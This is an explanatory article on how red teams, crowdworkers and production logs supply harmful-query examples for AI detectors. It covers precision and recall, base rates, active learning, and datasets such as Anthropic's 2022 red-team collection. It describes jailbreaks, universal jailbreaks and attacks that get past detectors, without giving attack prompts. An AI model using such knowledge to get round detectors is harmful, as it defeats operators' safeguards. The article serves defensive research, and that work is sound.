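# How red teams, user reports and white-hat testing supply the harmful queries that AI detection systems learn from

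## What are red teaming, white-hat testing and harmful-query detection?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. In computer security it is one kind of white-hat testing, which covers every authorised attempt to break a system so that its owner can learn of the flaws and repair them. Harmful-query detection, a newer practice, runs a separate model alongside an AI system such as a chatbot to identify requests that the system should not fulfil. The detector learns from examples, and many of the useful ones come from people who deliberately try to break the AI model, or from what ordinary users typed into it or reported.

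### Harmful queries and detectors

A harmful query is a request that an AI system should refuse, block or flag under its operator's policy. Some requests, such as one for help making a nerve agent, are harmful under practically every operator's policy. Whether others are harmful depends on the setting. A question about lethal doses of a medicine is routine in a hospital's reference tool but may be worrying in a chat app for teenagers.

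A detector, also called a classifier or guard model, is a model that scores a query, a reply or a whole exchange for harmfulness but doesn't act on the score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a detector with downloadable weights, leaves the action to the application around the detector, which may let the query through, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it or pass it to a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a research tool can apply different thresholds to the same score.

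HaloGuard 1.0 sits in front of the model and reads only the incoming query. This saves compute, because the model never has to answer a blocked query, but it means the detector can't check the reply. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, put a second detector behind the model because the reply to an innocent-looking request can drift into operational detail halfway through. Their detector, which they trained on 478,532 responses, scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, so the application can cut the reply off partway.

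A detector that reads only replies can also miss harmful ones, because some look harmless until one reads the query. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a detector for the whole exchange. It first scores the query alone, then scores the reply as it grows, taking the query into account. This took about 50% more computation than the pair of separate detectors it replaced. The team reduced the computation by using a less demanding detector to screen all traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to the more demanding one. A later version, whose first stage reads the internal activity of the guarded model, flagged 0.05% of production traffic (what real users send to a deployed system).

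Detecting harmful queries is different from training the model to refuse them. Refusal training changes the model itself, whereas a detector is usually a separate part that an operator can retrain or adjust the threshold of without changing the model. Most systems can use both. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes them as successive stages in which the detector filters the request, the model tries to refuse whatever gets through, and the detector can then check the reply. An attacker therefore needs a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a query it should refuse, that also gets past the detector. In that paper's tests, one automated attack method still succeeded more than half the time with either of two detectors in place. The worst case for an operator is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful queries in a domain such as chemical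 weapons.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a detector gives each of 100 queries a score between 0 and 1, and ten of the queries are harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every query that scores above it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
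| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 86 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100% | 25% |

Recall is the share of harmful queries that the detector catches, which is eight out of ten at a threshold of 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged queries that really are harmful, here eight out of twelve. The other four are false positives, and if the application blocks flagged queries, four people are wrongly refused. Lowering the threshold raises recall but adds false positives. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that whether to prioritize recall or precision is a policy choice, which depends on whether the operator cares more about risk or usability. Plain accuracy is a poor guide in either case, because a detector that never flags anything classifies 90 of these 100 queries correctly.

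AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The usual stepwise method multiplies each precision by the recall gained at that step and adds the products, which for the table gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.75. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that assigned its scores at random would get about 0.10, the share of harmful queries in the set. The measure suits rare categories because it leaves out the many harmless queries that the detector correctly passes. For the same reason, an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test queries were harmful. That share, called the prevalence, is far below one in ten in production traffic.

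When a defense relies on a detector, low recall can make the defense fail. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a detector decided which queries would get extra protection. The researchers ran it on the 300 harmful behaviours of HarmBench, a public test set, and it classified 116 as safe, a recall of 61%. Those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that design. The researchers then applied the protection to every request instead, although the system handled harmless requests somewhat worse as a result.

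### From war games to language models

The use of red for the enemy is older than the term "red team". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. The Prussian army adopted the game for training officers in 1824. The American term "red team" dates from the Cold War. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with coining it for the technique of assigning some of one's own people to play the enemy, and attributes the choice of red to the Soviet Union. In the simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, red was the Soviet side and blue the American.

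Some of these teams did more than play games. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, describes a US Navy programme that began in the early 1970s and was still running three decades later. The programme looked for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might use to threaten American missile submarines. The Board defined red teams broadly, including devil's advocates and independent advisers as well as surrogate adversaries, and it listed attacks on computer systems as one of the things a surrogate adversary might do.

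By then such attacks had a long history. In the early 1970s the people who carried them out were called "tiger teams", and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, noted that no known tiger team had yet failed to get in. Anderson was still unimpressed by the method, because the results depended heavily on who was on the team and repairing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team ever did fail to get in, Anderson argued, the security of the system would still be unknown. The practice spread anyway. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had red teams assessing classified systems in the 1980s, and in 1997 the agency played the attacker in a large Defense Department exercise with mock cyberattacks.

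*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made an early proposal to bring red teams to AI. It focused on security problems, such as AI-assisted hacking, but suggested that red teaming AI more broadly would probably do good too. Majumdar and colleagues write that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background had heard of red teaming. The following summer, more than 2,000 volunteers gathered at DEF CON, a hacker conference, to get large language models to produce harmful content.

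Red-teaming a generative model can still mean testing its security, but Gillespie and colleagues observe that it increasingly means provoking the model into saying things it shouldn't. Majumdar and colleagues regard this as a narrowing. In their view, red teaming began as a way to question an entire plan, including whether to build the system at all, and the search for flaws in finished models has crowded that out. They may well be right about what was lost, but the narrower practice is useful for detection. When a tester gets a chatbot to misbehave, the result is text that a detector can learn from, rather than a route into a network.

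### The vocabulary of security testing

*Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes NIST, the US standards agency, which defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". This authorisation separates the work from crime. In AI, the team may include programs that generate attacks for the people running them.

A penetration test is narrower than a red team exercise. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* describes assessors trying to get round or defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. Its entry for *red team exercise* describes targeting an organisation's missions and business processes under conditions close to real ones. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) makes a different distinction, in which red teaming models an adversary and maps possible weaknesses from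 that adversary's point of view, while penetration testers actively look for holes. Practitioners do not keep the terms strictly apart, and usage is even looser in AI. "White hat", the old name for hackers who look for weaknesses on the owner's behalf, covers all of this work. Google similarly describes its AI red team as "ethical hackers".

Owners can also invite outsiders to look for flaws through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for flaws reported under published rules. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, runs a reporting platform for federal agencies on which bounties are optional. Each agency sets and funds its own payments, and the platform passes them on to the researcher. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a briefing on federal disclosure programmes, compares bounties with two other arrangements. An ordinary disclosure policy lets anyone look for flaws,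 a bounty programme adds payment, and a penetration test is private and uses hired researchers.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishing it only after they have had time to act. CERT/CC is a long-established centre for handling such reports, and its guide *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties concerned, and then disclosing the flaw and its remedy to others, including the public. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, described a similar sequence at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* launch event, in which the hacker talks to the maker, the maker sends out a patch, and the hacker then gets to brag. The practice used to be called "responsible disclosure", and CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* treats the two terms as equivalent.

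Researchers who look for flaws run a legal risk, so some system owners offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban those who test in good faith within stated rules. US federal policy requires agencies to declare such research authorised. White-hat testing assumes that somebody can patch the flaw, which is only partly true of a model that can produce harmful text in countless ways.

### Measuring the model, teaching the detector

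When a red-teamer gets a guarded model to answer a harmful query, one way the owner can use the result is to count it. The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this rate is specific to a particular session and may not be reproducible, and that it means little if the attempts are unrelated to the application's purpose.

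Cunningham and colleagues instead gave red-teamers eight target questions about weapons of mass destruction and recorded a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair of detectors (0.019 per thousand) and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange detector (0.009 per thousand). The improvement is plausible, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would turn up about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer would occur by chance roughly one time in five. Anderson's objection also still applies. When a later two-stage version was tested, participants in the company's bounty programme found no attack that drew answers to all eight questions in nearly the detail an unguarded model would give, but expert red-teamers outside the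 programme found universal jailbreaks with much effort and automated tools.

Developers can also label a successful attack and train the detector on it. Lenin and colleagues do this continuously, with a weekly round of red-teaming. A seed set is a first collection of labelled harmful queries, from which developers build a larger training set. They can also use active learning, in which the current detector's scores determine which unlabelled examples people label next.

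An attack is less useful for testing a detector that has already trained on it, because catching it again is only weak evidence that the detector would catch attacks nobody has tried yet. A careful team therefore holds some attacks back for testing. Between training and testing, attacks can also help set a detector's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their lightweight first-stage detector so that it flagged the vast majority of the examples in their internal red-team collections.

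Failed attacks are also useful for training a detector. A harmful query that the model refused only lowers the attack success rate, but once somebody has labelled it, a detector can learn as much from it as from one that got through.

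## Why must harmful examples be sought out?

Harmful queries are so rare in a service's traffic that people reading it at random would find almost none. A detector for the service could pick out the likely ones for them to read, but nobody can train a detector without examples, a problem engineers call a cold start.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI built the detector behind its moderation service, which flags sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At those rates, a team labelling random prompts would need about 2.5 million to find 1,000 examples of self-harm, and nearly 6 million to find 1,000 hateful threats.

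### How rare harmful queries are

Those figures predate ChatGPT. Newer estimates are of a similar order, although they count different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages and possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01%. The numbers are higher when people are counted instead of messages. About 0.15% of the users active in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, found that 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user.

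None of these figures exactly measures the prevalence of harmful queries. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts usually needs a careful answer, not a refusal, and the closeness of 0.04% and 0.05% may well be a coincidence. But the figures do give a sense of scale. *Who's in Charge?* calculates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the paper's severe reality-distortion category. A large service therefore has plenty of examples in its logs, but they are hard to find.

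Labelling queries one at a time can also miss harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that seem ordinary until they are read alongside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, sometimes from a separate conversation. Someone labelling such a request by itself would probably mark it harmless.

### Why most alarms can be false

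Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries. If a million queries arrive and 0.04% of them are harmful, the detector catches 360 of the 400 harmful queries. It also flags 9,996 of the 999,600 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 360 out of 10,356 flagged queries, or about 3.5%.

Better recall would hardly help. If the detector caught all 400, precision would rise only to 3.8%. Fewer false alarms would help a great deal:

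| Harmless queries flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 9,996 | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 360 | about 1,000 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 360 | about 100 | 78% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) had already described this problem in computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of which came from break-ins. Even if a detector caught all 20, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and expected a security officer who kept receiving them to start ignoring every alarm.

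The best current detectors for AI traffic do much better than the 1% in the example. The latest system from Cunningham and colleagues flagged only 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for the first version Anthropic published. False alarms are only part of that 0.05%, so the system can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.05% of harmless queries. The flag rate doesn't measure how common harmful queries are, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the harmful queries the system missed.

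Developers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, which can hide how often a detector's flags would be wrong when harmful items are rare. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, ran such a test on a commercial service that screens messages between people for scams, bullying and similar harms. On English messages, its detector for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money, information or access) caught 92.5% of the harmful cases and flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. Of the messages it flagged, 95.7% were harmful (its precision). If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same error rates would reduce that share to about 18%.

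Most of Tuzhykov's harmless messages were deliberately difficult, such as genuine warnings from a bank, so the service would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday chat. It flagged none of the 99 messages on unrelated subjects. But the test was too small to show how rare false alarms are. Three of the six detectors raised none in English, on roughly 115 harmless messages each, yet the statistical margin still allowed for a false alarm rate of up to 3.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

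### Measuring prevalence

Prevalence is hard to measure when harmful items are rare, because a random sample of manageable size contains too few of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. Each day the system draws a sample that favours posts with high risk scores, then corrects for this by giving those posts less weight in the estimate. A post ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. Posts with very low scores still have some chance of selection, so the sample can include violations that the scoring model doesn't recognise. The method would also apply to queries to an AI.

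A language model then does most of the labelling of the sampled posts. Pinterest used to rely on human reviewers, which made prevalence studies slow and infrequent. The new system has run daily for more than a year, at less than a tenth of the cost. Dobi and colleagues show that the model's false alarms still matter. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false.

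A correction exists for this. If *m* is the share of items that the labeller marks as harmful, *r* its recall and *f* its false positive rate, then

true prevalence = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The detector in the earlier example flags 1.0356% of queries. The formula gives (0.010356 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), which is 0.0004, matching the example's original 0.04%. But the result is sensitive to errors in *f*. A team that believed the false positive rate was 0.98% when it was really 1% would get a prevalence of 0.062%, more than 50% too high. Published figures in the hundredths of a percent therefore deserve some caution, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that its own estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

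### How a poor detector finds better examples

A precision of 3.5% is too low for blocking queries but very useful for finding harmful ones. Someone who labelled all 10,356 flagged queries in the example would find 360 harmful ones, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about four. This is why active learning works for rare harms. The first detector only has to do much better than chance, and the examples it finds can train a better one.

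Markov and colleagues used public datasets to train the first detector, but had trouble finding any that covered self-harm or very graphic violence. So they had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write examples from templates that varied the narrator, the type of text and the quality of the writing.

After that they could search production traffic. In each round they drew a large random sample, masked the personal information in it and scored the prompts with the current detector. They then used three methods to choose which prompts people would label. They picked some at random, so that part of the training data would match the mix of real traffic. They drew others from the prompts that scored above a threshold, which were likely harmful. The rest were the prompts with scores closest to 0.5, where the detector was least certain and a label would presumably improve it most.

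The team compared this with random sampling. Both methods began with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the team trained a detector, scored 500,000 production samples and chose about 2,000 of them to label and add to the training data. The table shows the share of the chosen samples that belonged to each category.

| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
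| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 40% | 12 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Very graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

Over the three rounds, that comes to roughly 110 examples of self-harm from active learning and five from random sampling, and about 40 hateful threats against two. The ratios for the rarest categories are imprecise, because one more threat in the random sample would have cut the ratio for hateful threats from 22 to about 15. But the advantage of active learning is hardly in doubt, since it was at least tenfold in all eight of the team's categories. The detectors trained on the actively chosen samples also improved more in every category.

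A separate experiment compared sources of training data. The team trained one detector on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled production samples. It then measured each detector's AUPRC on production traffic.

| Category | Public | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
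| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Very graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Nearly all of the improvement in detecting self-harm came when the team added production samples. Public text was a poor substitute, probably because it was mostly short passages from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while the prompts OpenAI received were usually much longer. The synthetic examples did little for self-harm and made the detector worse at recognising graphic violence. These results may understate the value of synthetic data in general, because the team wrote many of the examples to correct mistakes about hateful content, where they did help.

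The rise in AUPRC from 0.063 to 0.621 is too large to dismiss, however the team chose its validation samples, but the exact scores are less certain than three decimal places suggest. The validation set had about 5,500 production samples. If the team chose them at random, only two to five would have involved self-harm, and an AUPRC based on so few would be very unstable. If it deliberately included more self-harm samples, the scores are steadier but would be lower on real traffic, where self-harm is rarer.

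The team also tried to get more out of the public data with a training technique that reduces a detector's reliance on differences between public and production text. The technique needed no labels for the production text, and it raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the labelled production samples were in the training set, it added only 0.011. Adding twice as much machine-written text as labelled data, without having people check the labels, made the detector worse.

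### Where red teams come in

OpenAI's red team tested this detector once it already worked, as a last check before the release of a new version, and supplied none of its first examples. The red team was looking for weaknesses that the test data hadn't revealed. Two of the problems it found, as Markov and colleagues report, were false alarms. The "#" sign raised a text's score for hate, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The word "black" could raise the scores for hate and violence, even in a sentence about hating black cats. Markov and colleagues improved the detector by writing synthetic examples to correct these errors and changing the mix of its training data.

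For other systems, red teams supply many of the examples. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that the AI company Reflection AI built to spot people using its model for cyberattacks. The developers trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation from an automated red team, outside vendors and deployment. The red team's goals came partly from the vendors and partly from catalogues of known hacking techniques. A language model labelled each piece, and the developers left out any piece for which the model couldn't settle on a label.

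The resulting detector caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in conversations it hadn't trained on, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations. Those harmless conversations were deliberately challenging, so the rate on everyday use should be lower. It would need to be much lower, because if the detector flagged 5% of ordinary traffic and only 0.04% of that traffic was harmful, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Developers can have a red team produce as many harmful examples as they want, but they can only measure how often the detector will wrongly flag ordinary users by running it on harmless traffic.

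Developers can also avoid the search by generating examples from written rules, as Cunningham and colleagues did for weapons of mass destruction. A general-purpose language model can also provide provisional labels before anyone has trained a detector. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a blog post by joejoe1313 (2025), summarises a Google method in which a language model labels a large pool of data, the system finds clusters where positive and negative labels overlap, and human experts review only those confusing cases. According to the post, this cut the training data needed by a factor of up to 10,000. OpenAI's cold start would be easier today, but a language model that labels real traffic still produces false alarms, and for a rare harm these can outnumber the correct detections.

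Red teams are most useful where searching traffic works worst. A new model has no traffic to search, and even a popular one may receive very few serious requests for help with a nerve agent. Active learning can also miss harmful queries. If the detector gives one a score near zero, selecting for high scores or uncertainty will not pick it, and random selection almost never will. Red-teamers can look for such queries on purpose, but what they write may not resemble what ordinary users type. OpenAI's results with public data suggest that this kind of mismatch can hurt a detector's performance.

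## How does a red team turn attacks into labelled examples?

A detector can learn from an attack only after somebody has recorded and labelled it. The first teams to do this on a large scale hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces. The workers attacked detectors at first and chatbots later.

### Attacking the detector

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) took its name and idea from a secure-programming contest and applied the idea to a detector of offensive messages. The team first trained the detector on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to break it by writing messages that they considered offensive but that the detector would not flag. A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat between strangers on the internet. Workers could earn up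 to five points, which were worth no money, and had two tries at each point so that they could learn from a failure. Once 1,000 messages had fooled the detector, the team retrained it on them, and the workers started again on the new version.

Their average score fell from 4.56 points out of five in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The later rounds had a stricter rule: a message had to fool both the original detector and the newest one. This explains little of the fall, because fewer than 1% of messages fooled the newest detector but not the original.

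The team also asked crowdworkers to write 3,000 offensive messages that didn't have to fool a detector. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the messages that had fooled a detector. The latter relied more on negation, figures of speech and world knowledge. The team then retrained the detector on each collection separately. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (twice their product, divided by their sum).

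| Test messages | Original detector | Retrained on freely written messages | Retrained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Freely written offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks on a detector | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original detector scored zero on the attacks because a message became an attack example only if that detector had let it through. Each retrained detector did best on the kind of message it had trained on. But the one trained on attacks was only about four points behind on freely written messages, while the one trained on freely written messages was about 26 points behind on attacks.

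Training on attacks also produced more false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, about one in ten of which was offensive, recall rose from 82% to 86% but precision fell from 85% to 71%. The extra false alarms would matter far more where harmful messages are much rarer. The attackers had supplied only offensive messages, so the researchers added nine lines of friendly small talk for every attack as harmless examples. Small talk rarely looks suspicious, which may partly explain the false alarms.

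### Attacking the chatbot

In a final round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. The average score went back up to 2.89, because a remark that is innocent by itself can be cruel as a reply. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) then had crowdworkers hold whole conversations with chatbots and try to goad them into saying something unsafe.

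Each conversation ran to 14 turns. The worker marked every reply from the bot as safe or unsafe, and guessed what share of the population would object to each unsafe reply. Three other workers later checked the labels. The collection, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are labelled offensive, and people wrote two thirds of those, often to provoke the bot. Xu and colleagues trained a detector on the collection, and it worked better than existing detectors as a filter for a chatbot.

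### Anthropic's 2022 collection

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers attacked Anthropic's models. The 324 workers, all in the United States, made these attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

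The instructions told workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave a short list of possible topics, but didn't define harm. They also asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. Each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack, then talked for about four turns with one of several models, without knowing which one.

At every turn the model produced two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply, and each choice produced a label. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. A four-turn conversation therefore produced four comparisons and one rating. Workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful.

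### How a choice becomes a score

The comparisons were the training data for a harmlessness model, which reads a reply in its conversation and gives it a score, with lower scores for more harmful replies. Nobody ever told the model what score a reply should get. It had to find scores that fitted the workers' choices. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on a South Korean family of language models, describes the usual method for learning from such comparisons. If reply A has the score *a* and reply B has the score *b*, the model's prediction is

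probability that a worker finds A less harmful = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)),

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose A scores 1 and B scores −1. The formula gives 88%. Training then adjusts the model to make the workers' actual choices more probable, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability. If the worker did find A less harmful, the penalty is only 0.13. If the worker found B less harmful, it is 2.13, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong have the most influence on it.

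Only the difference between two scores matters in this formula. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so no score naturally marks the point at which a reply becomes harmful. The workers' choices don't mark it either, because a worker has to pick the better reply even when both are harmless or both are terrible. The scores are still good enough for ranking. Anthropic used the model to pick the two least harmful of 16 candidate replies, and the system that did this was the hardest of all to attack, although many of its replies were evasive. To block or flag replies, a developer would also need a threshold, and setting one requires examples that somebody has labelled harmful or harmless outright.

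The workers compared replies but never labelled their own messages, which leaves a further gap for anyone who wants to detect harmful queries. A developer could treat every message in the collection as harmful, since all belong to attacks, but an attack may well open with an innocent question. Ganguli and colleagues tried to estimate how harmful the workers' intentions were by running the harmlessness model on the workers' descriptions of their planned attacks. This was a questionable use of the model, which had trained only on replies from an AI.

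### Faults in the data

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging about 620 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also much better at attacking than others. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual workers, and their conclusions about which models were harder to attack still held. But the adjustment can't add variety to the attacks, so a detector trained on them would mostly learn the habits of those 50 people.

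Some of those habits came from how workers were paid. Mechanical Turk workers earned more by finishing more sets of conversations, so some used a template, a fixed sentence with blanks for a group of people and a letter of the alphabet. They could produce many attacks with little thought by filling in the blanks, but such attacks add little to a dataset besides size.

The ratings were unreliable too. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks and rated its success on the same scale as the attacker. Ganguli and colleagues measured how well the four people agreed with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

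kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Kappa was 0.32 on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, counting a 3 or 4 as a success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings. Part of the first rise probably comes from the measure, which treats a 3 and a 4 as being as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4.

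If raters call 35% of attacks successful, as the attackers did overall, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters would disagree on nearly one attack in four. Two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree 54.5% of the time (0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65), and a kappa of 0.49 raises that to about 77%. With this much disagreement, it is hard to know whether a detector that contradicts a label has made a mistake.

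Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks in the collection that asked for computer code, such as a program for attacking a website, even though the models had trained partly on code. Staff who attacked the models informally also found successful types of attack that the collection didn't contain. The reviewers tagged their 1,000 attacks by topic, most often as discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behaviour such as lying, or bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. This mix reflects what the workers thought of and were willing to write about, and there is no reason to expect it to match production traffic.

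### Attacking several models at once

NAVER Cloud gave its annotators more specific instructions. Each annotator received a topic, such as illegal activities or professional advice, and a type of attack, and planned a scenario around them. The annotator sent each message to several versions of the model at once and scored the replies from 0 to 7. The conversation continued from the most harmful reply, for up to seven turns.

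Scoring several replies yields more comparisons per turn than choosing between two. Four replies with four different scores make six pairs, whereas Anthropic's workers produced one pair each time. The scores also show how far apart the replies were. But NAVER ranked replies by an overall score that combined harmlessness with helpfulness, so the more helpful of two equally safe replies ranked higher. That suits a model that has to be both harmless and helpful, but a detector trained on the same ranking would learn to mark down some replies for being unhelpful.

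If no reply earned a perfect score, the annotator wrote a better one. It had to be safe, helpful and correct, and NAVER encouraged annotators to offer objective information or suggest an alternative rather than simply refuse. The chatbot trained on these replies. They could also help train a detector, which could learn from harmful and safe answers to the same query that the topic alone doesn't make a reply harmful.

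The protocol requires more of its annotators, who had to pass a Korean comprehension test and learn the company's ethics principles. Assigning them topics ensures that each listed harm is covered, but Anthropic's looser instructions are better suited to finding harms that nobody at the company has listed. Ganguli and colleagues thought combining the two approaches might be worthwhile.

### Crowds and experts

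A crowdworker can recognise an insult but usually can't tell whether instructions for making a drug or a bomb would work. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't know which of their workers could, and suggested bringing in outside organisations with the right expertise. Without that expertise, workers may label a reply by how dangerous it sounds, even though a language model can produce nonsense that sounds dangerous.

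This is less of a problem for labelling queries, because a request for a bomb recipe is harmful whether or not the recipe works. But borderline cases still require experts, for example to tell a chemistry student's question from the same question asked as a step in making a weapon. Experts can also write the kind of query that a capable attacker would send and a crowdworker would be unlikely to think of.

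Employees don't fill all of these gaps. Majumdar and colleagues point out that most red-teamers employed by companies have little training in languages, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is still done only in English.

Some red-teamers are experts because they have experienced the harm being tested. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, whom many Koreans look down on, and asked them to draw out that prejudice from chatbots such as ChatGPT. Working for 45 minutes each, they made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Many based their scenarios on their own experiences, such as losing tutoring work to graduates of famous universities. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in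 which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Some of the disagreement that kappa measures may therefore reflect who is judging, and a majority vote would discard that information.

The records from this study also contain much more than a rating from 0 to 4. For every attempt, the participant saved the whole conversation, named the stereotype, marked the decisive passage and explained the judgement. This work is slow, and participants received $38 each, or about $9 per attempt, although this also paid for surveys and an interview. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that their crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Crowdworkers are the obvious choice for common harms that anyone can recognise, but their cheaper labels may be of little use for other harms.

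### Recruitment and instructions in 2025 and 2026

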